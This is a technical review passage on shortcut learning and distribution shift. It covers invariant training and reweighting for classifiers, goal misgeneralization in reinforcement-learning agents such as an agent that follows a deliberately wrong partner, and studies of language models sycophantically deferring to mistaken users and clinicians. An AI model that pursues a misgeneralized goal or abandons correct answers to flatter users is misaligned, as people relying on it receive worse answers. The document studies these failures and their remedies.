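Reweighting can also lose its effect if a network trains until it fits every example, because giving an example more weight, like duplicating it, doesn't change the max-margin classifier. Early stopping or a penalty on large network parameters can help, and Sagawa and colleagues stress the importance of such regularisation.

### A known cue without counterexamples

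If every cow in the training data stands on grass, there are no counterexamples to reweight. Someone who knows the cue can still remove it, as researchers did when they trained networks on uncoloured digits. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe data augmentation, which makes random changes to training images, as a way to remove features. Randomly recolouring the images, for example, makes colour useless as a cue.

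Surner and colleagues instead edit a small number of images to make pairs that differ only in the shortcut, such as the same bird pasted onto water and onto land. Before each ordinary update, an extra update makes the network's internal responses to the two images more alike. If the network's predictions differ between the two images in too many pairs, the method keeps the ordinary update smaller than the extra one.

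They tested this on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in every training image. Worst-group accuracy rose from 37.9% with ordinary training to 86.3% with only 124 pairs. On CelebA, where an AI image editor made the pairs by changing each person's apparent gender, worst-group accuracy reached only 74.7%. These pairs were less reliable because it is hard to change gender in a photograph without also changing properties such as hairstyle.

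### Several training settings

Often nobody knows which cue will mislead, but the data come from several hospitals, countries or years. Invariant training looks for a way of representing the inputs such that the same final classifier is best in every setting. The practical version, IRMv1, minimises

sum over settings *e* of [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rᵉ(*w* × Φ) at *w* = 1)² ]

Φ is the whole model, which turns an input into a score, and Rᵉ(Φ) is its average loss in setting *e*. Without the second term, which is a penalty, this would be ordinary training. The number *w* multiplies every score and is fixed at 1. The slope measures how the loss in setting *e* would change if *w* moved slightly, so a slope of zero means that no small rescaling of the scores would reduce that loss. Squaring the slope makes positive and negative values count equally, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

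The penalty is easy to calculate in a two-cue version of Colored MNIST from Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*. They use a squared loss, half the squared difference between the score and the right answer (+1 or −1). Suppose a model gives a score of *c* to one colour and −*c* to the other. If colour has a correlation of ρ with the answer, then

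loss = ½(1 + *c*² − 2*c*ρ)  and  slope = *c*(*c* − ρ)

The slope is zero only when *c* equals ρ or when *c* = 0, which means always guessing. If ρ is 0.6 in one setting and 0.8 in the other, no nonzero *c* makes the slope zero in both. The digit has a correlation of 0.5 in both settings, so a model that scores digits at ±0.5 has no penalty in either. Its total loss is 0.75. The table compares it with a model that scores colours at ±0.7.

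| Colour's correlation in the two settings | Total loss, colour model | Total squared slope | λ above which the digit model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.0098 | about 24 |
| 0.69 and 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.000098 | about 2,450 |
| 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.51 | 0 | none |

If the difference between the settings is ten times smaller, the required λ is a hundred times larger. If the settings don't differ at all, even an unlimited penalty has no effect, and invariant training gives the same result as ordinary training, as Grunenwald and colleagues found with text. Randomly splitting one dataset in two doesn't help, because both halves have the same correlations. For the same reason, *Invariant Risk Minimization* warns that shuffling data from different sources destroys the information the method needs.

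Small differences are also hard to distinguish from chance. With 1,000 images per setting, a measured correlation of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.02, as large as the difference between 0.69 and 0.71. Chance also makes the stable cue appear to vary, so a model trained with a very strong penalty will stop using that cue too. Kamath and colleagues show this using three settings where the digit is wrong 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% of the time instead of exactly 25%. As λ grows without limit, the best solution becomes a model that scores every image zero.

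On the original Colored MNIST, invariant training averaged 70.8% accuracy in the training settings and 66.9% after the flip, where ordinary training scored far lower. However, Kamath and colleagues point out that the researchers had used test-setting accuracy to choose the options for invariant training.

### Did the benchmarks test for reversal?

The best-known criticism of these methods comes from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven image datasets. They tried three ways of choosing each method's settings, and under all three, no method beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average.

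Only Colored MNIST contained a deliberate sign change. The other six datasets varied things like digit rotation, picture style or the location of wildlife cameras. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that these changes affect the images but probably not the relation between image and label. Salaudeen and colleagues' searches suggest that some of these datasets may contain inversions, but average accuracy would not reveal them.

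Even on Colored MNIST, only one of the three test settings reverses the cue that ordinary training learns. When the researchers chose training options using images from that setting, invariant training scored 65.2% there and ordinary training 30.0%. Averaged over three settings and then seven datasets, this 35-point advantage adds only 1.7 points. Lower scores elsewhere offset most of that gain, including a 5.6-point deficit on DomainNet, a large collection of photographs and drawings, so invariant training finished with an overall average of 69.2%, against 68.9% for ordinary training. The benchmark is good evidence that these methods rarely help with ordinary shifts, but performance under reversal has little effect on its averages.

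The separate scores for Colored MNIST are a more serious problem for invariant training. When the researchers chose options by accuracy in the training settings, all nine methods scored between 10.0% and 10.5% after the flip. Invariant training still scored 10.0% when they chose options by testing each candidate on a training setting it had not seen. Colour is the better cue in that setting too, so this check favours models that rely on colour. To benefit from invariant training, a developer needs some counterexamples for choosing λ, either collected after the shift or made by editing. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a procedure for choosing its options.

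### When the objective itself fails

Other critics have shown that invariant training can fail even with unlimited data. Suppose grass and fences are both shortcuts for recognizing cows. In one country grass has a strength of 2 and fences a strength of 1, and in another the strengths are swapped. Each cue varies, but their sum has a strength of 3 in both countries. If the two cues are equally noisy, a model that adds them looks invariant, but it will still reverse if both cues later change sign. A third country where both strengths were 2 would expose the problem, because the sum there would be 4.

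*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that, for linear models with normally distributed features, invariant training needs data from more settings than there are shortcut dimensions. Otherwise, the solution with the lowest loss relies on shortcuts. Photographs may contain hundreds of possible shortcuts, but most datasets cover only a few settings.

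Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a nonlinear model that ignores the shortcuts on inputs like those in training but relies on them everywhere else. With 1,000 shortcut dimensions, one version of this model differs from the ideal one on fewer than one training example in 30 trillion, so the penalty is almost the same for both. If the shortcuts reverse strongly enough, its error rate is about 97.5% or higher. The theorem shows that the objective permits such a model, not that training will find it. Training can find a better one, as it did with the networks that scored 65% to 67% after the flip on Colored MNIST, though researchers needed test data to identify those networks.

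Kamath and colleagues found a different failure when the digit is right 90% of the time and colour is right 80% of the time in one training setting and 75% in the other. IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling all the scores would help, and a model can pass that check while using both cues. One such model follows the digit, with a score of 0.956 when colour agrees and 0.294 when it doesn't. It passes the check whatever the strength of the colour cue, so adding more settings of the same kind can't eliminate it. After colour flips, its loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for a model that uses only the digit.

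All three models follow the digit on every image and are right 90% of the time, so this isn't a reversal. The extra reliance on colour only makes the scores less accurate. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on the same task, invariant and ordinary training gave about the same loss after the flip.

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes an alternative objective, MRI-v1, that partly answers these criticisms. On one version of Colored MNIST, ordinary training had a test loss of 1.44. IRMv1 had 0.69, the loss of a model that gives both answers a 50% chance, so it had apparently avoided reversal by guessing. MRI-v1 was only slightly better, at 0.64. Its advantage was larger on a second version, where it had a loss of 0.29, compared with 0.47 for the best IRMv1 result and 0.73 for ordinary training.

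### Without group labels or separate settings

The most direct remedy is to collect training data in which the cue varies. In two of the three Colored MNIST tests, such data was enough for the model to learn the digits through ordinary training. Varied data also helped truth probes, and developers can train agents with varied partners for the same reason.

If the data contain some unlabelled counterexamples, a model's early mistakes can help find them. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one model, collects the examples it gets wrong, and gives them more weight when training a second. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains two models together, one of which is trained to rely more heavily on easy cues so that the other can learn from its mistakes. In the CelebA results collected by Surner and colleagues, accuracy in the worst group was 81.1% for JTT and 70.6% for LfF, compared with 47.8% for ordinary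 training. Their average accuracies were 88.0% and 86.0%, seven to nine points below ordinary training.

Wrong labels can undermine both methods, because the predictions of a model trained mostly on correct labels will also differ from the wrong ones. If 5% of the examples have misleading backgrounds and another 5% have wrong labels, roughly half of the examples that receive extra weight will train the second model on wrong labels.

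In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) propose the simpler change of raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. They found that networks trained with high rates relied less on shortcuts. They explain that large updates quickly make a network confident, so its loss on examples where the shortcut works falls close to zero while its loss on counterexamples keeps growing.

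Suppose a network with two possible answers follows a shortcut that is wrong on 2.5% of the training images. When all its scores have magnitude 1, these counterexamples contribute about 10% of the total logistic loss. When the scores reach magnitude 5, they contribute about 95%, so they dominate the updates as if someone had given them more weight. In experiments with an image network, test accuracy correlated strongly with the highest share of the loss that came from counterexamples during training.

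The effect appeared across several kinds of network and dataset, and the method adds no computation to training. But learning rates that are too high make training unstable, and the method still needs counterexamples. When counterexamples are too rare, confidence can also hinder learning, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR task. In most of Barsbey and colleagues' tests, the shortcut was uninformative rather than misleading. A network that relied on it completely would have scored at chance, so the results show reduced reliance but don't measure a reversal.

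### The cost on ordinary cases

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested whether training on many misleading cues protects a model against new ones. They studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, then used GPT-4o and human reviewers to find errors that a misleading cue could explain, such as judging that a person walking with ski poles is skiing. They generated images with and without each cue and kept the 124 cues that lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

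All 15 models tested scored below the random-guessing level of 40.7% on the 124 original questions. Since the questions came from GPT-4o's mistakes, these scores don't establish that the models' rules have reversed in general. On newly generated images with the same cues, seven of the 15 scored above that level.

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two models and tested them on original questions about cues that were not in the tuning data, and on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. The table gives percentage accuracy.

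| Tuning data | Misleading, Llama | Misleading, Qwen | Ordinary, Llama | Ordinary, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 35.2 | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| Original misleading questions | 59.2 | 45.6 | 66.5 | 81.4 |
| Generated misleading images | 80.0 | 78.4 | 56.8 | 67.2 |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2 | 64.8 | 64.7 | 74.5 |

Tuning on generated misleading images roughly doubled accuracy on new misleading cues but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 17 points for Llama and 14 for Qwen. On these figures, tuning improves overall accuracy only if misleading cases make up more than about 30% of the questions in use for Llama or 24% for Qwen. Adding ordinary questions to the tuning data lowers these thresholds to about 23% and 19%. These estimates are rough because each test had only about 25 original misleading questions.

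Yang and colleagues conclude that the models had relied on shortcuts for some of their ordinary accuracy. Another possible explanation is that the tuning taught a new shortcut. In every misleading example, the answer suggested by the most obvious cue is wrong, so a model could learn to avoid that answer. That would partly invert its old rule, which has the same drawback as inverting a model's answers by hand. The smaller loss with mixed data fits both explanations.

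A simpler remedy was to tell GPT-4o in its instructions to look for misleading features before answering. Its accuracy rose from 16.1% to 41.9% on the original misleading questions and fell from 80.5% to 78.6% on ordinary ones.

### Choosing a method

In the table below, 1 means the amount of computing that ordinary training takes. Most of the figures are Surner and colleagues' estimates, and none includes the work of labelling, collecting or editing data.

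| Information available | Method | Training cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for the groups in which the cue misleads | Reweighting or Group DRO | About 1 | Cues that nobody labelled; a weaker effect if the network fits every example |
| A known cue that someone can remove or edit | Removal, or training on edited pairs | 1 for removal, 1.5 to 3 for pairs | Edits that change other properties; other shortcuts |
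| Several settings in which the shortcut's strength differs | Invariant training | About 2, repeated for each λ tried | Too few settings; complete reversal if training accuracy decides λ |
| Some unlabelled counterexamples | JTT or LfF | About 2 | Extra weight on wrong labels; lower average accuracy |
| Some unlabelled counterexamples | High learning rate | 1 | Unstable training; little direct evidence on sign changes |
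| Examples of many different misleading cues | Fine-tuning on a mixture with ordinary cases | Depends on the amount of data | Lower accuracy on ordinary cases |
| Only data in which an unknown shortcut is always right | None of these methods | – | The data can't show which cue is stable, so a reversal remains possible |

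## Judging whether an agent's goal will work against its purpose

A classifier gives one answer at a time, but a single shortcut can guide a whole series of an agent's actions. Developers usually train agents by reinforcement learning, and even if the reward describes exactly what they want, the agent may learn to pursue something else that went along with reward in training. If it competently pursues that unintended goal after a shift, the failure is called goal misgeneralization. Unlike over-optimisation of a reward model, this failure doesn't come from an error in the reward.

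"Goal" here describes behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) attribute a goal to a system if its behaviour amounts to doing some task well. The system need not represent the goal or want anything. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the system can still do the intended task in the new conditions, perhaps after a little tuning. Otherwise, they count it as a loss of capability.

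In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) quantify this distinction by calculating the probability that an agent was heading for some goal rather than following a fixed rule that responds only to the square in front of it. On artificial paths in a small grid, this probability was 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The calculation needs a list of possible goals and quickly becomes impractical in complex environments.

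### An agent that followed the wrong partner

The clearest reversal in an agent comes from the system in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2022). The agent moves around a simulated landscape with obstacles and at least four coloured spheres. It has to visit the spheres in a cyclic order that changes randomly between episodes. It scores +1 for the first sphere it enters, +1 for each correct sphere after that and −1 for each wrong one. Following the cycle backwards also counts as correct. With five spheres, a random guess at the order is right about 8% of the time.

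The agent doesn't receive the order of the spheres, but in training it often had a partner that did. This "expert" bot visited the spheres correctly and sometimes disappeared partway through. The reward didn't depend on following the expert, but following was an easy way to find the order. The agent learned to follow the expert and to repeat its route after it had gone. In 1,000 trials where the expert demonstrated one of the two correct directions, every cycle the agent completed was in the direction demonstrated.

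Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. They ran each pairing with 100 random seeds, in worlds 32 metres across with five spheres. With the expert, the agent did about as well as the expert, according to the project's video page. With the anti-expert, the agent kept following its partner and scored far below a random policy. The agent receives its past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to behave as intended, which was to follow the partner until the first penalty and then explore.

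An agent gains 1 point for the first sphere and loses 1 for every later one, so if it follows the anti-expert to 20 spheres, it ends with −18. Shah and colleagues report that an agent that did nothing or acted at random would usually get 0 or 1.

Random action is an easy baseline to score below, because an agent that moves at random seldom reaches a sphere and is seldom penalized. A stricter baseline is a player who moves well but picks each next sphere at random. With five spheres, the rules imply that this player would lose about 0.2 points per visit on average. The follower loses 1 point per visit after the first, so its score is a reversal against either baseline.

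Shah and colleagues also turned the agent's view upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This kind of failure does limited harm because an agent that can't reach the spheres can't collect penalties. The agent with the anti-expert could still cross difficult ground and avoid obstacles, and it used these skills to reach one wrong sphere after another.

Random errors by the partner did much less harm than consistent ones. Bhoopchand and colleagues added noise to the expert partner's movements, which the agent had never encountered in training. The agent could still learn and remember the route with up to 30% noise, and it still succeeded by following at 50%. When the partner instead demonstrated a wrong route and then left, the agent repeated that route alone, so removing a bad partner may not end the harm.

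### How a fixed goal can change from useful to harmful

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows what changed. Suppose that each sphere the partner visits is correct with probability *p*. An agent that follows it earns, on average,

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1 per visit

The quantity 2*p* − 1 is +1 for a perfect partner, 0 for one that is right half the time and −1 for the anti-expert. It is also ρ in Li's two-cue model, with the partner's choice as the cue. The agent has the same goal in all three cases. A similar calculation applies to a language model that defers to its users when they are mistaken.

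An agent's total score is its average score per visit times the number of visits. If *p* is 0.25, a slow agent that makes 10 visits loses 5 points and a fast one that makes 40 loses 20. With a partner that is usually right, the faster agent would gain more, so tests with good partners would favour it even though it would lose more with a bad partner.

The model extends to agents that care about several outcomes. Let *g* list the weights that the agent's behaviour gives to each outcome, and let *r* list the weights in the true reward. The covariance matrix Σ records which outcomes go together among the available options. If the agent favours outcomes that score well on *g*, then

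change in average true reward = *k* × *g*ᵀΣ*r*

where *k* measures how strongly it can steer towards what it favours. The formula is exact if the outcomes follow a normal distribution and each one becomes more likely in proportion to e raised to the power of *k* times its score. For other distributions it is a good approximation when *k* is small. The term *g*ᵀΣ*r* is the covariance between the agent's score for each option and the option's true value.

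Shah and colleagues give a toy example that fits this formula. An assistant learns to book flights by watching Alice, who dislikes high prices, stops and night flights. Her true weights for cost, stops and night travel are −1, −5 and −3. The assistant learns 1, −5 and 2, so its signs for cost and night travel are wrong. The upper half of the table shows one of the choices it learned from. The lower half is an invented test in which every flight is non-stop.

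| Flight | Assistant's score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| *Training* | | |
| Cost 7, non-stop, night | 9 | −10 |
| Cost 4, one stop, night | 1 | −12 |
| Cost 8, one stop, day | 3 | −13 |
| *Test* | | |
| Cost 4, non-stop, day | 4 | −4 |
| Cost 7, non-stop, day | 7 | −7 |
| Cost 7, non-stop, night | 9 | −10 |

In training, the assistant picks the same flight as Alice because both care most about stops and only one flight is non-stop. The covariance between the assistant's scores and the true values is +3.6. At test, Alice's and the assistant's weights are unchanged, but the flights no longer differ in stops, so the assistant's choice depends on the weights that have the wrong sign. The covariance falls to −5.0, and the assistant picks the worst flight.

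The sign of *g*ᵀΣ*r* also changes if the goal itself reverses, from *g* to −*g*, so we need to check what the agent was pursuing. The sphere agent's path still matched its partner's, which is good evidence that its goal had stayed the same.

An agent can also change Σ through its own actions. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned 1 point for each tree it chopped down, and new trees appeared more slowly when few were left. By their formula, the chance of a new tree at each step is 29% with nine trees standing, 9% with one and one in a million with none. While the agent was still clumsy, chopping faster always earned it more points. As it improved, it cut down nearly all the trees, then earned almost nothing for a long time until it learned to leave some standing.

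When the researchers set the minimum regrowth to zero, the trees died out and the agent could never recover. A random policy, which rarely chops, would have kept most of its trees and continued to earn a little. The agent's skill therefore left it worse off in the long run than acting randomly would have, even though every tree it chopped earned a point.

### Wrong goals that do not reverse

Most of the well-known examples of goal misgeneralization are cases of weakening. In Langosco and colleagues' version of CoinRun, a platform game, the agent runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles and gets 10 points for reaching a coin. They trained it on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right end. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

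Chance level in this game is the score of an agent that plays well but ignores the coin, which it will sometimes hit by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated this by making the coin invisible. Their agent missed the visible coin slightly less often than the invisible one. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten random seeds and 1,000 test episodes, the rewards were nearly identical whether the coin was visible or not. The agent's goal had therefore become almost irrelevant to its reward, so *g*ᵀΣ*r* was close to zero, not negative.

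CoinRun also has no penalties, so no goal could have taken the score below zero. A designer could produce a reversal only by putting the coin where running right takes the agent away from it, or by penalizing the agent for reaching the end of the level.

The shield-collecting agent also lost reward without reversing. Shah and colleagues placed it in a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. An apple added 1 point, an attack subtracted 1 point, and a shield destroyed the monster that ran into it. They trained the agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around, and tested it for 200 steps.

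Trained agents often destroyed all the monsters after about 25 steps, which made further shields useless. The agent kept collecting shields and gathered fewer apples than one trained on 200-step episodes. But fetching a spare shield only wastes time, and the agent still collected some apples. Its goal lay somewhere between "always prefer shields" and the intended "prefer shields while there are monsters".

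Langosco and colleagues found a similar loss with keys and chests. Their agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. At test the ratio was reversed, and the agent often gathered all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. Its reward was much lower than in training, although the surplus keys did no damage in themselves.

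A language model made an even less harmful mistake. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions with two unknown variables. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When there were none, as in 6 + 2, it still asked one unnecessary question first, such as "What's 6?"

In all these cases, the damage depends on what happens when the agent pursues the learned goal in the new environment. There may be no consequence, as with reaching the end of a CoinRun level, or a delay, as with collecting spare shields and keys. With the anti-expert, nearly every step of pursuing the goal brought a penalty.

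### Finding out which goal an agent has learned

A developer has to identify an agent's goal before estimating its effect, and behaviour in training often fits several goals. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues separated these explanations by letting the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time.

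The agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, suggested a different goal. It gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no significant difference to these values. Someone who inferred the goal from the critic alone would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

An agent's choices between objects can also be misleading about its goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that such preferences could change when only the random seed used in training was different. A post on the same study, which covers more than 1,000 agents and 10 million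 test episodes, attributes the behaviour to agents detecting the object through one colour channel. Tests on one agent may therefore not predict the goal of another trained the same way.

Brown and Young (2026) ran a more systematic test in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had one target, and the other 96 trained in two stages, each with a target. They then tested every agent on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen, with 100 episodes for each pair.

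They summarised each agent's preferences by giving every object a score, so that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

A score difference of 1 means the agent picks the higher-scoring object 73% of the time, and a difference of 3 means 95%. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object was picked more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Training did nothing to make the agents consistent about unfamiliar pairs, so this is good evidence that agents can keep coherent preferences after a distribution shift.

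Here shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the yellow gem result. After training on a second target, agents were still attracted to features of the first, even when the second target didn't have them. If the two targets shared a feature, agents became more attracted to it and learned less about the second target's other feature. Training an agent on the same two goals in the opposite order could therefore give it different preferences.

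Training on one feature could also make an agent value another less. This is Brown and Young's closest result to a goal that changes sign, but it isn't strong evidence of one. The scores measure only how much an agent prefers an object relative to others, so a low score may mean that the agent ignores the object rather than avoids it.

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history by tracking a few hidden variables and simulating how each stage of training would change them. It predicted preferences well across a larger set of 298 agents and also worked for kinds of training it had not been fitted to. This gives developers a way to estimate *g* in the formula. To predict a reversal, they would still need to know how the preferred objects relate to reward in the new environment.

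### Remedies for agents

As with classifiers, the most direct remedy is to break the link between the unintended goal and the reward during training. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement in CoinRun when only 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last 20% of each level, and their agent then found coins anywhere. Their shield-collecting agent behaved correctly when training episodes lasted 100 steps instead of 25, because it then experienced periods without monsters.

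A little variety in training isn't always enough. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, a mouse learned to go to the top right corner, where the cheese always was. When the researchers moved the cheese around within a gradually larger region near that corner, the mouse did better on fully random mazes, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

For the agent with the anti-expert, Bhoopchand and colleagues propose a corresponding remedy of training with varied partners, including noisy ones and ones with different aims. They expect the agent would learn when to trust a partner, but they did not test this. Their training already adjusted the size and roughness of the world and the partner's speed and disappearances. It never included a partner that was consistently wrong, so the agent had no reason to learn to check whether its partner was right.

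Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, analyse how rare such revealing situations can be before training fails to correct the goal. Suppose total reward in a level runs from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from its usual corner in 1% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may produce this mouse. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of levels after the shift, and going to the corner loses more than 0.8 in each of those, the mouse's average score will be more than 0.72 below the best possible.

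The theorem shows that ordinary training allows this outcome, not that it will happen. In CoinRun, changing 2% of the training levels helped a great deal. Loss in the theorem is also measured from the best possible score, not from chance, so the theorem covers weakening as well as reversal.

As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues study training the agent against an adversary that picks the levels. Regret is how far the agent's score on a level falls short of the best possible score. The adversary chooses levels with high regret, and the agent learns to reduce it. If a mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can keep moving the cheese away from the corner until ignoring it no longer works. They prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the minimum, its score under any mixture of the available levels will be within the same margin of the best score.

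In the grid-world experiments, ordinary training on random levels produced goal misgeneralization. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, but they did not always find the ideal behaviour and sometimes still misgeneralized. The method requires a simulator that can produce levels that reveal the misgeneralization, and a reward that is correct in those levels. For the sphere agent, the adversary would need to control whether the partner is honest, as well as the terrain.

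An agent can also ask for help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite 2024 work by Trinh and others on agents that detect unfamiliar situations and accept a penalty to ask an expert what to do. Shah and colleagues suggest a related method: a system keeps several models that all fit the training data and defers to people when the models disagree. They warn that the system may defer too often if it acts only when all the models agree.

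Either method could miss an anti-expert that looks just like the expert. The situation is familiar until the first wrong sphere, and models that have all learned to follow would continue to agree. A useful detector would have to trigger a request for help when the agent receives unexpected penalties.

Developers can also vary only the training conditions they think of. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurant tables whenever Alice wanted to see friends. During the pandemic, she would prefer video calls, but the training data would have had no examples of her meeting friends without eating out.

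### How much the examples reveal about frequency

Shah and colleagues caution that they designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization, so the examples provide little evidence of how often it occurs. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, an online post, includes some details from memory about how the experiments came about. The shield experiment needed a lot of adjustment. At first the agent ran away from the monsters, so the researchers made the monsters faster. At another stage the agent moved too aimlessly to count as competent.

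The researchers left out other attempts that failed to show a clear wrong goal. In one, they expected a language model that had learned to summarise news to invent facts when it summarised essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but its behaviour seemed odd rather than like the competent pursuit of a goal. Without a count of such failures, we can't tell from the published successes how often such attempts succeed.

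The anti-expert case is better evidence because nobody set out to create an agent that would follow a bad partner. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, say that they didn't design this behaviour and that it came from earlier work. But researchers did design the anti-expert to be wrong at every step. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can produce a goal that reverses under some conditions, but not that an agent is likely to meet those conditions. In the simple model, following a partner that is wrong 20% of the time still earns 0.6 points per visit.

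Shah and colleagues suggest getting a better estimate by taking features that never vary in training, changing them at test time, and counting how many of the changes produce goal misgeneralization. Recording whether the agent scores below a random policy after each change would also show how often reversals occur.

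## Judging whether a language model's values can invert

The agent that followed the anti-expert kept the same goal, and only the results of pursuing it changed. People also worry that a language model trained to be helpful and honest could come to prefer harm and deceit. A model's "values" here, like an agent's goal, are a pattern in its behaviour, meaning the kinds of answer it tends to give when several are possible.

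A well-behaved model can start doing harm in three ways. It may have a single disposition, such as agreeing with its users, that does harm when those users are wrong. It may have learned different dispositions for different kinds of prompt, and then receive a kind that brings out a bad one. Or further training may change its values. A distribution shift doesn't change the weights, so it can cause harm in the first two ways, but it can't change the model's values.

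### Agreeing with users who are wrong

Many language models tend to agree with their users' stated opinions, which researchers call sycophancy. The user's opinion is a cue that favors the wrong answer when the user is mistaken.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, deliberately produced this failure. They fine-tuned models on questions in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and asks whether it is right. In every training example, the user was right and the model confirmed the answer. In the tests, the user was wrong, for example proposing 8 for 48 and 18 instead of 6. A model that still agreed had learned to confirm answers instead of checking them, since nothing in its training data favoured checking. They excluded runs in which the models did not become sycophantic, so the experiment doesn't measure how often such data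 produce sycophancy.

Most models also use what they know about the question, so a user's opinion shifts their accuracy without fully determining it. If a correct opinion raises accuracy by *g* points and a wrong one lowers it by *l* points, users' opinions help on average only when the share of users who are right is greater than *l*/(*g* + *l*).

*Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) measured both effects in five OpenAI models on 14,042 four-option exam questions. The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, got 68% right when the student gave no opinion. Its accuracy rose by up to 14.7 points when the student suggested the right answer and fell by up to 15 points when the student mentioned a wrong one. Students' opinions would raise its average accuracy only if they were right more than about half the time. The gap in accuracy between right and wrong opinions was about 30 points for this model but only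 8 for GPT-4o.

GPT-4.1-nano scored 53%, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so its rule had weakened rather than reversed. But it did worse than it would have without an opinion in the prompt, and that comparison matters more to a student deciding whether to mention one.

Doctors' opinions had a more lopsided effect in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026). Lopez, Everett and colleagues gave 61 published medical cases to 21 versions of eight models and asked for a list of possible diagnoses. When the case came with an expert's list, the models included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. When it came with a list that lacked the right diagnosis, they included it 5.4 points less often. These lists lowered the rate from 75.5% to 65.1% for GPT-5 without reasoning and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o.

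By the formula, the doctors' lists would help on average if more than 21% of them contained the right diagnosis. This figure makes deference look better than it is. The expert's list already contained the right diagnosis, and Lopez and colleagues say some of the gain probably came from models repeating it. Repeating a doctor's list adds little if the doctor is right, and it deprives a doctor who is wrong of an independent opinion that could have helped.

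They also tested what happened when a doctor argued for a particular diagnosis after the model had chosen one. GPT-4o always accepted valid corrections, but it also gave up a right diagnosis 97% of the time when the doctor argued for a plausible wrong one. With more reasoning, GPT-5 kept its right answers more often (93.8% of the time, up from 54.3%) but accepted far fewer valid corrections (26.3%, down from 86.4%). The extra reasoning seems to have made it less likely to defer to the doctor, whether or not the doctor was right. Opening the doctor's notes with an admission of low confidence was a simpler and more selective remedy. With that change, GPT-5 recovered the diagnoses it had lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of expert notes.

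A stronger tendency to agree can push accuracy much lower. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compares four personas of a model, which scored about the same on neutral questions. When a user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, final accuracy was 81.9% for the objective persona, 59.6% for the baseline and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. If each question had eleven or fewer fixed options, random guessing would have scored higher than 8.7%, and the most sycophantic persona's result would be a reversal in the strict sense. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, ChatGPT's diagnostic accuracy also fell, from 57.5% with a neutral prompt to 43.5% with a misleading hint and 28.5% when the wrong hint seemed authoritative.

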